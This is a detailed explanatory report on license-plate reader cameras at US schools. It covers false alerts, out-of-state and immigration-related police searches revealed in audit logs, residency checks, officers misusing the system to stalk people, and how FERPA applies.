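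The cameras are more useful after something has happened. In the unnamed Georgia district, two parents argued through their car windows in the drop-off line, and one of them brandished a gun and drove away. The other ran inside with part of the plate number and a description of the vehicle. School staff and police searched nearby Flock cameras, found the car and caught the suspect. The cameras did not prevent this threat, but they may have prevented another. Of the school cases Flock has published, this one best supports the cameras, but Flock gives no name or date, so nobody outside the company can check it. Ohio State University also said plate-reader data helped investigators find a possible suspect's vehicle after a homicide near its campus, according to edCircuit.

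The cameras may be most useful for investigating nighttime burglaries. If someone breaks into a school at 3 a.m., only a handful of cars will have passed the gate, so police can look into each of them, whereas at 3 p.m. there would be hundreds. The cameras don't record a burglar who comes on foot.

### Misread plates and wrongful stops

An alert can be wrong because the camera misread the plate or because the list was out of date. Flock has put its accuracy at anywhere from 93 to 99 percent, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) calculates that at 93 percent, the cameras would make over a billion errors a month, because they read more than 20 billion plates. That may overstate the danger, because some of those errors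 are presumably plates that the camera failed to read at all, which can't trigger a false alert. IPVM, which tests surveillance equipment, found in 2021 that the cameras also got the state wrong about 10 percent of the time, according to Gadget Review's *The $7.5 Billion Death Trap*.

A camera can read most plates correctly and still produce mostly false alerts. Police in Roseville, California, reviewed 1,427 Flock alerts from 2023 and 2024 and found that 71 percent came from misread plates, according to records that Business Insider obtained and Carscoops (2026) describes. One innocent driver set off alerts repeatedly because the software kept reading a 9 as an 8. This result covers only one city, and Flock has retrained its software many times since, but no other city seems to have published a comparable review, and Flock doesn't publish its error rates.

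Officers don't always check that the camera read the plate correctly. In Sherwood, Arkansas, in February 2026, a camera misread one digit, and police held a couple at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby sat in the back of the SUV. In Morristown, Tennessee, in 2024, officers detained two grandparents at gunpoint in front of their three-year-old granddaughter after a mix-up between the letter O and a zero. Also in 2024, a camera in Toledo, Ohio, read a 7 as a 2. Police stopped the truck's owner, Brandon Upchurch, and set a dog on him. He went to the hospital and then spent several hours in jail, as Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras Are Going To Get Drivers Killed* recounts.

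In July 2026, the Institute for Justice published a review that found 27 such cases since 2018. Its running list has since grown to 37, involving several makes of camera. In nearly two thirds of the original 27, officers drew their guns before they noticed the mistake. None of the entries mentions a school's camera. The list comes from news reports and court records, so it surely misses many stops that ended in an apology. Wrongful stops at gunpoint are still very rare compared with the billions of readings made each month, but one in a school pickup line would be especially bad.

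Misreadings caused only about a third of the cases. In most of the others, people had entered the wrong plate, left a recovered car on the list or misunderstood the system's information. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Los Angeles Police Department Automatic License Plate Reader System* (2026) better shows how common outdated entries are. It covers August and September 2025, when the department's cameras, from Flock and two other companies, read 210.5 million plates. Police recovered 337 stolen cars and made 74 arrests with the system's help, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*. In another 161 cases, the camera had read the plate correctly but the car turned out not to be stolen.

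The headline overstates the inspector general's findings, because the report does not establish that officers pulled over all 161 drivers. Still, there was about one outdated match for every two stolen cars that police recovered. The results were no better in Oak Park, Illinois, which published regular reports on its alerts until it dropped Flock in 2025. In a typical period, at least a third of the stops prompted by Flock alerts there ended with police releasing the driver because of bad data.

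### How often would a school's alerts be right?

A fairly accurate camera can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 2,000 vehicles pass a school's camera each day and 1 in 5,000 is on a list. Suppose also that the camera catches every listed vehicle and wrongly matches 1 in 2,000 unlisted ones. The school would then get an average of 0.4 true alerts and 1 false alert a day, so about 29 percent of its alerts would be right.

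The camera wrongly flags only one of every 2,000 unlisted cars, but most of its alerts are still wrong because unlisted cars far outnumber listed ones. The result matches Roseville's 29 percent, but that doesn't confirm the assumptions, since many other combinations of rates would give the same answer.

Over a 180-day school year, the school would get 252 alerts, or about seven a week. A staff member can compare each photograph with the plate on the list before anyone acts on the alert. The table assumes this person never rejects a true match.

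| What the school does | Alerts left | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 252 | 72 | 180 | 29% |
| The check catches 80% of misreadings | 108 | 72 | 36 | 67% |
| The check catches 95% of misreadings | 81 | 72 | 9 | 89% |
| The check catches 95%, but a third of the true matches are out of date | 81 | 48 | 33 | 59% |

The check takes a few minutes a week and improves accuracy more than any likely upgrade to the camera would. But it can't catch an outdated entry, because the plate in the photograph matches the one on the list. The last row uses roughly the proportion found in Los Angeles. To catch outdated entries, someone has to ask the agency that listed the car whether it is still wanted.

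At a real school, unlike this one, the same cars come back every day, so false alerts would tend to hit the same few drivers repeatedly, like the one in Roseville. A teacher whose plate is one character away from that of a stolen car might set off an alert every morning until somebody fixed the error.

The number of false matches also depends on the length of the list. The FBI's list has had about a quarter of a million plates, so a misread plate has many chances to match one. A school's own list might have 30. A school that used only its own list would get very few false alerts, and the true alerts would be about the people it bought the cameras to watch for. But it would miss a stolen car in the parking lot unless the police were checking the same camera against their own list.

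## Can police elsewhere search a school's cameras?

Police elsewhere can search a school's cameras if the school shares them. A district that joins the national lookup opens its cameras to thousands of police departments, and it can also approve agencies one by one. An investigation published by The 74 and The Guardian in February 2026 found that police around the country had run hundreds of thousands of searches across one Texas district's cameras in about a month, and that a small share of them were to help enforce immigration law.

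### The logs from six Texas districts

The NOTICE Coalition, a national network of researchers and activists who want to end the mass surveillance of young people, gave The 74 audit logs from six Texas school districts. The 74's reporters also filed records requests, counted the searches whose stated reason related to immigration, and asked the police agencies and districts involved about their findings. The coalition is not neutral, but the logs come from Flock's software, and several of the agencies confirmed that they had run the searches.

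All six districts' cameras fed into the national database, and out-of-state officers searched them far more often than the districts did. The detailed figures come from Alvin, the district south of Houston with eight cameras. From December 2025 to early January 2026, a period that included the winter break, more than 3,100 police agencies ran more than 733,000 searches that covered Alvin's cameras, an average of about one every four seconds.

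Thirty agencies gave an immigration-related reason for 620 of these searches. Flock's menu has separate entries for "Immigration (civil/administrative)", which covers searches for people in the country unlawfully, and "Immigration (criminal)". Some officers added a note such as "I.C.E.", for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that arrests and deports people inside the United States. Others wrote "CBP Investigation", for Customs and Border Protection, which includes the Border Patrol.

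The 74 obtained the Alvin district's camera settings, which suggest that its police cannot search for immigration purposes even on their own cameras, while officers from other states can. The 74 found no evidence that any school district had used its cameras for immigration enforcement or knew that other agencies were doing so. Alvin's spokesperson supplied the records but did not comment on them.

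### Why a search in Georgia reaches a school in Texas

A national lookup automatically checks every shared camera, so an officer in Georgia can search a Texas school's cameras, and appear in the school's audit log, without knowing it has any cameras. Lt. Curtis Phillip of the police in Mesquite, Texas, told The 74 that there was "no efficient mechanism" for excluding schools.

The Texas Tribune analyzed a month of searches of a much larger camera network, which the Texas Department of Public Safety, the state police, keeps along highways and state roads.

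| | Alvin's schools | Texas state police |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2025 to early January 2026 | June 2026 |
| Cameras | 8 | at least 940 |
| Agencies that searched | over 3,100 | 3,075 |
| Searches | over 733,000 | about 615,000 |
| Searches with an immigration reason | 620 | 111 |
| Share of all searches | 0.085% | 0.018% |

The Alvin school district's eight cameras were searched more often than a group of more than 900 cameras on major roads, though the counts come from different months. If police were choosing cameras by location, the road cameras should have attracted far more searches. The number of searches in a school's log therefore mostly reflects how many searches police run nationwide, and is almost no evidence of their interest in the school.

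An entry in the log also doesn't mean that a camera had recorded the car. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a study of Flock records from Washington State, explains that the logs include the details of each search but not its results. If a national search reached about 90,000 cameras, only eight of them were Alvin's. Nearly all the searches from Florida or Indiana must have found nothing on those eight.

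A search by a nearby agency is more likely to find something, because someone who lives in one county may well drive past a school in the next. The log includes immigration searches by a constable's office in Galveston County, which borders Alvin's county. But nobody has shown that one of Alvin's cameras helped immigration authorities find anyone.

Search counts from different schools' logs also can't be added together, because one officer's national search for one car appears in the log of every school in the network. If 100 districts each found the same 620 entries, there would still have been only 620 searches.

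### What the 620 searches were for

About one search in 1,200 had an immigration reason, and three agencies ran most of these searches. A sheriff's deputy in Grant County, Indiana, ran 238 of them, or 38 percent. The Texas state police and the Florida Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission, whose officers normally enforce hunting and boating laws, each ran more than 60. The other 27 agencies averaged fewer than ten each.

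The Grant County searches were labeled "Immigration (civil/administrative) – Test". The deputy may have been trying out the software, in which case the real total would be 382, or one search in about 1,900. But Jay Kay, the chief deputy, told The 74 that the searches were part of "a confidential investigation". The Waco Bridge (2026) reports that officers elsewhere have used "test" as filler, along with "sus vehicle" and random strings of letters. It would be a mistake to discard the 238 searches, or to treat each one as an attempt to deport someone.

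The 74 also found that searches for civil immigration reasons were more than twice as common as those for criminal ones. The Grant County searches are all labeled civil, and without them the two totals would be much closer.

Some agencies said their officers had chosen the wrong label. In Little Elm, Texas, a detective picked "immigration" while helping the Department of Homeland Security, the parent of both ICE and CBP, with a sex-crimes investigation and a terrorism case. Capt. John Samples called that "not the best course of action". The police in Texas City blamed a "clerical error" and denied using Flock to enforce immigration law. In Mesquite, Phillip said officers were looking for a man wanted on felony charges who they believed was also in the country unlawfully. His department's label, "Immigration (criminal)", was arguably accurate, but the purpose of the search was not to deport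 him.

Other agencies confirmed that they had been helping federal agents. Lt. Blake Hitchcock of Carrollton, Georgia, said agents were working with an officer who had access to Flock, "and they asked him to run it and they did". He said his department would help with any immigration case, "no questions asked". In Galveston County, Constable Justin West said that deputies used the cameras to learn the "locations and travel patterns" of people they wanted to arrest, and that the searches had led to several arrests.

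Galveston's deputies can do this themselves because the county takes part in the 287(g) program, which gives local officers some of the powers of federal immigration agents. An officer in the program doesn't need a request from ICE, so a rule against sharing records with federal agencies would not stop the search. Three of the ten agencies with the most immigration searches in Alvin's log also take part in the program, which has grown by 600 percent in President Trump's second term.

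Schools should be most concerned about what a search reveals about travel patterns. A lookup can show up to 30 days of a parent's visits, and a parent who picks up a child at 2:50 every afternoon will probably be there at 2:50 tomorrow. The Trump administration has ended a longstanding policy against immigration enforcement in and around schools, and The 74 reports that agents have targeted families at drop-off and pickup. There is no public evidence that anyone used a school's camera records to plan an arrest at drop-off or pickup.

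### Why the labels may undercount

An officer who is helping ICE can just as easily choose another reason. 404 Media's *Police Told to Be ‘as Vague as Permissible’ About Why They Use* describes how a police intelligence center in the Houston area, whose members include the FBI and ICE, warned officers to be vague about their reasons. The center was worried that people could use HaveIBeenFlocked, the website that publishes searches, to retaliate against officers, but 404 Media found that the center offered no evidence for this.

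Even federal agents often gave vague reasons for their searches. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights found that when Border Patrol agents searched cameras in Washington State in 2025, some entered "immigration" or "USBP", but others entered only "investigation" or "targeting".

The 74 counted 620 immigration searches in Alvin's log based on what officers wrote down, so the count misses any that were labeled as something else. If just 1 percent of the searches in the log were immigration searches with another label, that would be more than 7,000 searches, about 12 times the number The 74 could identify. Nobody knows whether the true share is 1 percent or close to zero.

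In December 2025, the month Alvin's log begins, Flock started requiring officers to choose a standard offense type for every search, which should make honest labels more consistent. Susie O'Hara, a city council member in Santa Cruz, California, doubted that this would help and worried that an officer could pick a more "palatable" offense, according to Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026). That month, Flock also hid sensitive details in the logs to protect officers and active investigations from public records requests, which leaves reporters and parents with less information to check the labels against.

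Unreliable labels also make it hard to interpret the lower share of immigration searches in the Texas state police's log. Police may have run fewer of them by June 2026, or they may have learned to enter a different reason. The two logs also differ in other ways, since Texas departments with direct access ran many of the searches in the state's log.

A hot list can help immigration authorities without anyone running a search. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) reported that the FBI's database includes an "Immigration Violator" file, to which only ICE can add records. Some of the plates in it are connected with administrative warrants, which ICE agents issue without a judge. A police department that selects this file in Flock's settings gets an alert when one of the cars passes a camera. ICE does not get the alert, but the department can call ICE or stop the car itself. These alerts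 would not be counted as searches in a school's log. EFF asked departments around the country for their settings but had received only 13 sets of records when it published its findings, so it is unclear how many departments use the file, let alone how many school police departments do.

### How Border Patrol got into Huffman's cameras

The Huffman district, northeast of Houston, gave the Border Patrol direct access to its cameras in May 2025. According to The 74, the administrative assistant to the district's police chief granted the access. The district said it was reviewing the matter and declined to comment further, so it isn't known whether the chief, the superintendent or the school board had agreed.

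An agency with direct access can search for vehicles by description, while the national lookup accepts only complete plate numbers. Border Patrol agents could probably have searched for every white pickup that had passed one of Huffman's cameras that week. They also didn't need a local officer to run the search. The 74 did not publish how many searches the agents ran on Huffman's cameras.

Approving requests is often treated as a routine chore, which may explain why an assistant would make such a decision. Dave Maass, who has studied plate readers for a decade at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told The 74 that police agencies rarely question requests for access. He compared them to grandparents who accept every friend request on Facebook.

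Huffman wasn't unusual. In Washington State, at least eight police and sheriff's departments shared their cameras directly with the Border Patrol at some point in 2025. The University of Washington researchers call this direct sharing the "front door". They use "side door" for a search that a local officer runs for federal agents, as in Carrollton.

### Flock's reply

Flock did not respond to The 74's questions, but it has answered the general charge many times. In *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026), Flock Safety answers "No". The company says that customers own their records and decide who may search them, that sharing with federal agencies is off by default, and that ICE has no direct access to cameras or data unless a customer deliberately allows it. In January 2026 Flock added a switch that lets any police customer turn off all federal sharing at once.

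This is consistent with the public records as a description of who has accounts today. Alvin's log dates from after Flock ended its federal trials, and the immigration searches that The 74 described came from state and local police. But searches from other agencies' accounts can still help ICE, as the Carrollton case shows. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reported in May 2025 that local police were running searches for the agency, and they were still doing so that winter.

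Garrett Langley, Flock's chief executive, had denied that the company had federal contracts, but in August 2025 he acknowledged trials, which Flock calls pilots, with Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations. In *Ensuring Local Compliance*, Langley (2025) wrote that some of the company's public statements had "inadvertently provided inaccurate information". He said that the trials were meant to combat human trafficking and fentanyl, and that Flock had paused all of them.

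Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE, tested the product from March 3 to May 1, 2025, according to Flock's own timeline. The CBP trial ran from May 9 to August 24. The University of Washington researchers found Border Patrol searches in Washington police logs between exactly those dates, which is good independent evidence for the timeline. By that timeline, Huffman approved the Border Patrol in the month the CBP trial began.

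The trial was short, but CBP regularly searched more than 80,000 cameras, according to 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide*, and one police department said it had not known that it was sharing with the agency. On the day of Langley's statement, the Associated Press reported that an Illinois state audit found that CBP had accessed the state's data.

At least ten Washington police departments that had never explicitly approved Border Patrol access also found the agency's searches in their logs. The researchers call this a "back door", a term that Flock rejects. They could not determine how the agents got access, but suggested that the departments might have joined the national lookup, which requires ticking one checkbox. That is likely, because Flock says it removed federal agencies from the national lookup in August 2025. Until then, a department that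 joined to help police in other states find stolen cars may also have been opening its cameras to the Border Patrol. The same would apply to a school district that had joined by then, although no published school log shows this.

So the statement that customers decide is true, but a customer can make the decision without understanding it. The Texas state police told The Texas Tribune in July 2026 that only agencies with signed agreements could access its cameras. There were 206 such agencies, yet more than 2,800 others had searched the network in June. When the newspaper asked why, the department said that it would begin limiting access to the agencies with agreements. If a state police force could be wrong about who was searching its cameras, a school district with eight of them could easily be wrong too. (Whether such sharing is lawful is a separate matter, and varies by state.)

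### The police case for wide searches

Police run national searches because they often don't know where a car has gone. Hitchcock cited a 2020 case in which Carrollton officers used Flock to rescue a one-year-old kidnapped at gunpoint about 60 miles away. In December 2025, plate readers helped police trace the suspect in the shooting at Brown University, in Rhode Island, to a storage facility in New Hampshire, where they found his body. Without shared records, investigators would have had to guess which departments to call.

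The sheriff's office in Coweta County, Georgia, ran 6,700 searches that reached the Texas state cameras in June 2026, more than any other agency outside Texas. Cpl. Jacob Herbert told The Texas Tribune that none of them focused on Texas. He said investigators search nationwide when they have a legitimate need to find someone and too little information to narrow the area.

Flock also says that police often cooperate with federal agents on matters other than immigration. In a June 2025 statement, the company said police in Taylor, Michigan, had worked with Homeland Security Investigations on a case involving an online child sex trafficking ring, which led to seven arrests. A rule blocking all searches for the Department of Homeland Security would also have blocked the search in that case.

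These are good reasons for a national lookup, but they don't show that it needs to be as open as it is. More than 58,000 of the June searches of the Texas state cameras were for traffic infractions, including running stop signs and following too closely. That is over 9 percent of the total, and more than 500 times the number with an immigration reason. Some were probably ordinary searches by Texas police rather than national ones, but few people would defend searching another state's school cameras over a stop sign.

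The case for including schools is even weaker. Eight cameras add very little to a network of 90,000. A school's camera is most likely to matter when a child has gone missing from that school, and local police would handle that case. The district could share its cameras with them directly and stay out of the national lookup. It would presumably lose the ability to search cameras elsewhere, but that matters mainly to districts with their own police force.

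### Later findings on campuses

Similar searches soon turned up in the January 2026 log of Ball State University in Indiana, which David Covucci, a journalist who covers college sports, obtained. 404 Media's *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* reports that the Florida wildlife commission ran 38 immigration searches that covered the campus, each reaching more than 5,000 networks. Nine other agencies also ran immigration searches that month, including the Texas state police and the Grant County sheriff's office, which both appear in Alvin's log.

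If a national search reaches every participating school, the same agencies should appear in logs from Texas and Indiana, as they do. This is weaker evidence that immigration searches were spreading, because the two logs may overlap by a few days in January and could contain some of the same searches. The Florida commission's searches have a clear explanation. Governor Ron DeSantis had enrolled nearly 800 of its officers in the 287(g) program in August 2025, and his office told 404 Media that such work with ICE was "NOT out of the ordinary".

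In 2026, Lamont Dodson, the Cleveland school district's chief of safety and security, assured residents that no police force other than Cleveland's could search the district's 201 cameras and that nobody had run an immigration search on them, according to Government Technology's *Cleveland Residents Call Upon Schools to Remove Flock Cameras*. That is hard to reconcile with the audit that Wild reported, in which law enforcement from outside the area had run 92 percent of the searches. Both could be accurate if the district changed its settings after the period the audit covered. The outside searches don't prove that any were for immigration, but they make it harder to rely on Dodson's assurance that none were.

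Cleveland, which has 100 cameras of its own, had said that nobody could use them for immigration enforcement. Public records then showed more than 160 immigration searches in 30 days. City officials called this a "data fluke" and said that Flock had wrongly connected the fire department's drones to a national lookup tool. If they are right, nobody at the city noticed Flock's mistake for months.

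## What do school police and individual officers search for?

School police mostly search for cars connected with everyday trouble on campus. In logs from six Texas districts, The 74 found searches for "road rage", "speeding on campus", "vandalism" and "criminal mischief". Plate readers don't measure speed, so officers searching for a speeding car are presumably trying to identify one that somebody complained about.

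Lamont Dodson, the safety chief of Cleveland's school district, told Signal Cleveland that the district uses its cameras mainly when someone steals a car from school property. Thieves and vandals had recently broken into several staff cars in school parking lots. Dodson said the district also searches to help the city's police, or when it learns that an unauthorized vehicle has been on its property. The evidence in favor of plate readers is strongest for car theft, so searching for stolen cars is sensible, though it does more to protect staff property than to keep students safe.

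Aldrete reports that school police in Clark County, Nevada, gave much less detail, labeling their 2025 searches only as investigations or with a case number. The commander of their investigations bureau wrote in an email that Flock could have helped with an arrest at Canyon Springs High School, apparently the arrest of an assistant principal accused of sexual misconduct with a student.

A department memo that took effect on August 24, 2026, allowed searches only in cases involving felonies, firearms, narcotics or child endangerment, and only with the commander's approval. It still let investigators use the system to establish a suspect's "pattern of conduct", which means tracking a car over days or weeks. Because there are cameras all over the Las Vegas area, a search for a student's car might show where it went on Saturday night. Athar Haseebullah, who directs the ACLU of Nevada, called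 it dangerous for school police to be able to look up "your kids' locations off site".

### Residency checks

Some schools now have police search for a family's car as part of a residency check, an inquiry into whether an enrolled child lives in the district. Public school districts generally admit children who live inside their boundaries, and some parents give a false address to get a child into a better district. Schools have traditionally checked by asking for a lease or a utility bill, or by sending someone to the house.

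The best evidence comes from EFF's *More License Plate Reader Mission Creep* (2026), by Dave Maass and Rindala Alajaji, which sorted millions of police searches from Flock's audit logs by the reason officers had entered. The police at Buford City Schools, a Georgia district with about 6,000 students, stood out for running more than 375 residency searches between January 2025 and March 2026. These made up over half of all their searches in that period, and three quarters in the first three months of 2026.

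Buford's residency searches averaged about 25 a month. Clark County's school police, in a district about 50 times as large, ran about 70 searches of any kind in a year. But the Buford searches may involve far fewer than 375 families, because an officer can search for the same plate many times.

Some of the Buford officers wrote only "RV" as their reason. EFF interprets this as residency verification, not recreational vehicle, and is almost certainly right because the district has confirmed that it uses Flock to verify residency.

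Some of the searches covered more than 5,800 networks around the country, although the officers only wanted to know which side of a local boundary a family lived on. A search that wide can also reveal when the family went to the doctor or a place of worship, and where they went on vacation.

A district spokesperson defended the practice, saying that Buford is "highly sought-after" and has "ongoing challenges with residency fraud", and that Flock is one of several tools it uses to protect the system for families who do live there. The concern is reasonable, since a family with a false address takes a place that local taxpayers fund. A plate search is also cheaper than paying an investigator to watch a house, and some parents might prefer it to an early-morning home visit. But no one has published how many of the searches uncovered a false address.

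In Delhi Township, Ohio, the town's police ran 35 searches related to students at five schools over three months in the spring of 2025. After EFF asked about the searches, the department reviewed them and said officers had searched only when they believed a form submitted by a parent contained false information, rather than checking every form. The district warns parents that giving false information may be a felony. The department did not say how much evidence an officer needed before searching or how often the suspicion proved correct, but it promised to document such searches better.

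Police in Cortland, Ohio, and Lincoln, Alabama, also ran school residency searches. EFF lists five more agencies separately because their officers entered only "residency" or something similar, so those searches may have had nothing to do with schools. One of the five is the Illinois Department of Natural Resources, which may well have been checking hunting licenses, since residents pay less for them.

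### What a plate search shows about where a child lives

Suppose a ten-year-old girl's parents are divorced. Her mother rents an apartment inside the school district, and her father lives four miles outside it. She alternates weeks between them, and the parent she is staying with drives her to school.

A girl might split her time between her mother, who lives in the school district, and her father, who lives outside it. An officer who looks up the father's plate for the past 30 days will see his car pass a camera near his house in the morning and, on about ten of those days, another near the school 20 minutes later. The records would look the same if the girl lived with him all the time and he had lied on the enrollment form. A search for the mother's plate would suggest that the girl lived in the district. If the cameras keep only seven days of sightings, the officer's conclusion may depend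 on which week they search.

Searching for both parents' plates would suggest shared custody, but it wouldn't show which home counts as the student's residence, because that depends on the custody order and the enrollment rules.

The records are only a little more useful when a child has one home. Most cameras stand along roads, so they rarely show where a car spent the night. A camera at the entrance to a subdivision gives better evidence, because it can record a car entering every evening and leaving every morning. Even then, the car may belong to a grandmother who drives the child to school. A lack of sightings near the family's stated address is very weak evidence that they live elsewhere, since there may be no camera on that street.

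A plate search can give a district a reason to ask for more documents, but it can't prove where a child sleeps. A lease or a home visit is more direct evidence and doesn't involve collecting records of a month of the family's other trips.

Town police also use the network for small matters. EFF found that 26 agencies had run searches because of noise complaints, some of them across 6,500 networks, and that several had run searches related to job applications. Police in Little Elm, Texas, ran ten searches labeled "EMPLOYMENT" across 6,306 networks.

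### Officers who searched for private ends

The residency searches were part of the job, but other officers have used the cameras to track people they knew personally, most often a current or former partner.

In Kechi, Kansas, a police lieutenant began sending his ex-wife messages about where she had been. He knew the restaurant where she had celebrated her birthday and the day care center she had kept secret from him out of fear, according to The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). He pleaded guilty to stalking and a computer crime and received 18 months of probation. In Braselton, Georgia, search logs show that the police chief looked up his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m.; he died before his trial.

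In December 2026, investigators in Vero Beach, Florida, accused an officer of running about 360 searches on people in his personal life (Sutton, 2026, *Vero Beach officer arrested, accused of misusing Flock camera system*).

### How many cases there are

The published totals grew quickly in 2026, partly because each source counted something different. *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (Ingraham, 2026) reported at least 14 cases in April and "dozens" by August. The Washington Post used police and court records to count officers whom the authorities had charged or accused. InvestigateTV, a television news unit, included officers whose departments had only put them on leave. The longest list is *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), which the Institute for Justice compiles from news reports and public records.

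| Date | Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | at least 14 | Cases of romantic stalking | Ingraham |
| August 2026 | at least 50 | Officers charged or accused, 46 of them over Flock searches | The Washington Post |
| August 2026 | more than 70 | Staff put on leave, fired, arrested or convicted over Flock | InvestigateTV |
| September 2026 | 197 | Incidents of all kinds, including misread plates | Institute for Justice |

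Nobody should add these totals together, because they overlap. The Post, for example, drew some of its cases from the institute's earlier work.

The figure of 197 also needs to be broken down before anyone uses it as a count of misuse. The institute classifies 31 of the incidents as errors, such as misread plates, and 21 as various other problems, such as improper sharing with federal agencies. The rest are 56 cases of stalking and 89 of "non-law-enforcement use", a category that includes cases in which the department never said what the employee had done. The institute also usually lists each officer separately, so eight suspensions in DeKalb County, Georgia, count as eight incidents.

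The remaining 145 cases vary widely. A deputy in Tift County, Georgia, was demoted for looking himself up. An officer in Lufkin, Texas, faces 100 felony counts. More than 10,000 of his searches allegedly targeted a former girlfriend or her acquaintances, according to the Institute for Justice.

Courts have resolved only a few of the cases. The database and the Post's article together include six officers who pleaded guilty or no contest, or were convicted by a jury, after tracking partners, relatives or people close to them. The longest prison sentence was six years, for a former California deputy whose crimes also included hiding a camera in a bathroom.

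Six out of 145 is a poor measure of how many allegations are true, because many of the cases were only a few months old and departments often fired people after an internal investigation without waiting for a court. Prosecutors in some states may also have no suitable charge. In Idaho, a sheriff repeatedly searched for his wife's car and said he had been checking that the system was reliable. The state's attorney general declined to prosecute him, partly because misusing a plate reader is not a separate crime there.

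### How the cases came to light

The people officers followed often had no way of finding out. The Braselton chief's former girlfriend took her car to a mechanic three times to look for a tracker before he told her in a text message that he had used Flock. He said he had looked only once, but months later she entered her plate on HaveIBeenFlocked and learned the real number of searches. A woman in Massachusetts, who said she had changed her identity to escape an abusive officer, discovered his searches on the same website.

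Other cases surfaced more or less by luck. 404 Media's *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People* reports that an officer in Orange City, Florida, searched for his ex-girlfriend's plate at least 69 times, her mother's 24 times and her father's 15 times before a colleague noticed. In Milwaukee, a detective's alleged misuse came out after his department assigned him to investigate another officer's. Reporters' questions exposed officers in Louisiana and Florida.

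By the summer of 2026, audits were finding many more cases of misuse. That April, Flock had introduced optional software that flags suspicious habits, such as repeatedly searching for one vehicle. AJC (2026) describes dozens of resulting cases in Georgia, where Savannah alone fired six police employees. In Hall County, northeast of Atlanta, investigators reviewed 758 searches, marked 85 as suspicious and found that seven employees had broken the rules, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Another Hall County sheriff’s deputy resigns over Flock access; 7 cases total*. The sheriff fired three, and the other four resigned.

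Georgia accounts for 68 of the Institute for Justice's 197 incidents, probably more because many Georgia agencies checked their logs than because the state's police are less honest. The council that licenses Georgia's officers had 38 open cases of alleged Flock misuse in September 2026, but that count is incomplete because departments don't have to tell the council about suspensions of less than 30 days, according to WSB-TV.

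Reading the stated reasons for searches, which is how EFF found the residency checks, would not expose most personal searches. According to the criminal complaint against an officer in Menasha, Wisconsin, he labeled searches for his girlfriend "welfare" checks. He has pleaded not guilty to misconduct. In Norfolk, Virginia, three vague entries ("cj", "stolen" and "inv") accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches, and one officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing. Officers who stalk someone are usually caught because they search so many times, so one who looks up an ex only once or twice will probably escape notice.

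Flock says that a small share of its 140,000 active users misuse the system. A spokesperson once put the number at fewer than 15 cases nationwide, according to FOX6 News' *Milwaukee police audit shows Flock camera uses, possible misuse*. That number is badly out of date, but even 145 cases would be only about one per 1,000 users. The true share must be higher, because many departments have never checked for misuse. None of the law-enforcement officials The 74 contacted said they used the audit logs to check whether their own staff's searches were legitimate.

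### School officers and school cameras

Only one of the 197 incidents involves an officer assigned to a school. In August 2026, an internal audit in Houston County, Georgia, found that a school resource officer had used Flock to track family members and coworkers. Her agency suspended her without pay, and she may face criminal charges. The entry does not mention any students.

No entry mentions a school district's police force or a school's camera recording the person being followed. There is no public evidence of such a case, although the entries rarely identify the cameras involved and a district could have handled one without making it public.

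## What does the law allow?

In most of the United States, a public school may photograph every car that enters its grounds, keep the pictures for weeks and let police from other places search them without a warrant. No federal statute specifically covers license-plate readers. Three bodies of law could still limit what schools and police do with the records: FERPA, the federal law on students' education records; the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches; and state statutes. Nobody has settled how FERPA applies to the cameras, and federal judges now disagree about how the Fourth Amendment applies.

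### When is a plate record an education record?

FERPA, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974, applies to schools that receive money from the US Department of Education, which means nearly all public schools and few private ones. Parents have the right to see their child's education records, and the school generally needs their written consent to disclose them. Those rights pass to the student when the student turns 18 or starts college.

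An education record must relate directly to a student and be maintained by the school or someone acting for it. Under the Education Department's 2018 guidance on photos and videos, a picture does not relate directly to a student who merely appears in the background. It does if, for example, the school uses it to discipline the student. In *Bryner v. Canyons School District* (2015), Utah's Court of Appeals treated a surveillance video of a fight between students as an education record. By the same reasoning, a routine picture of a car at the gate is probably not an education record, but one that a dean uses to prove that a senior skipped class probably is.

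The word "maintain" could also matter. In *Owasso v. Falvo* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that papers students grade for each other in class are not education records, and suggested that the law covers files kept in a records room or a permanent database. Flock deletes sightings after a week or a month, so a district could argue that it doesn't maintain them in that sense.

The biggest gap in FERPA is an exception for records that a school's "law enforcement unit" creates and keeps for a law-enforcement purpose. The unit can be a police force or any other person or office that the district has officially designated to enforce the law or keep the school safe. The Education Department says small districts often choose a vice principal. A district can therefore put most of its plate records outside FERPA by having the unit run the cameras. The exception doesn't cover records that the unit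 makes solely for another purpose, such as school discipline, or copies that other school offices keep.

FERPA lets a company such as Flock hold education records if it does work that the district's employees would otherwise do, gives the district direct control over how it uses and keeps the records, and doesn't pass them on without authority. Storing sightings on Flock's servers can probably meet those conditions. The national lookup is much harder to defend, because a police officer searching from another state isn't doing the school's work. FERPA allows disclosure to police in an emergency or under a subpoena, but has no exception for routine police searches. A district that joins the national lookup is therefore relying on the position that its plate records aren't education records. No court or agency appears to have decided whether they are.

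### A student's car, a parent's car and a city's camera

Suppose a 17-year-old drives her car to school. The school issued her parking permit, so it can easily connect the plate to her name. If school police record the car for security and keep the sighting themselves, the law-enforcement exception very likely applies. If an assistant principal looks up the car to see whether she left at lunch and puts the result in her discipline file, that result is probably an education record, which her parents can ask to see. If the front office runs the camera and nobody has looked up the sighting, it falls between these two cases.

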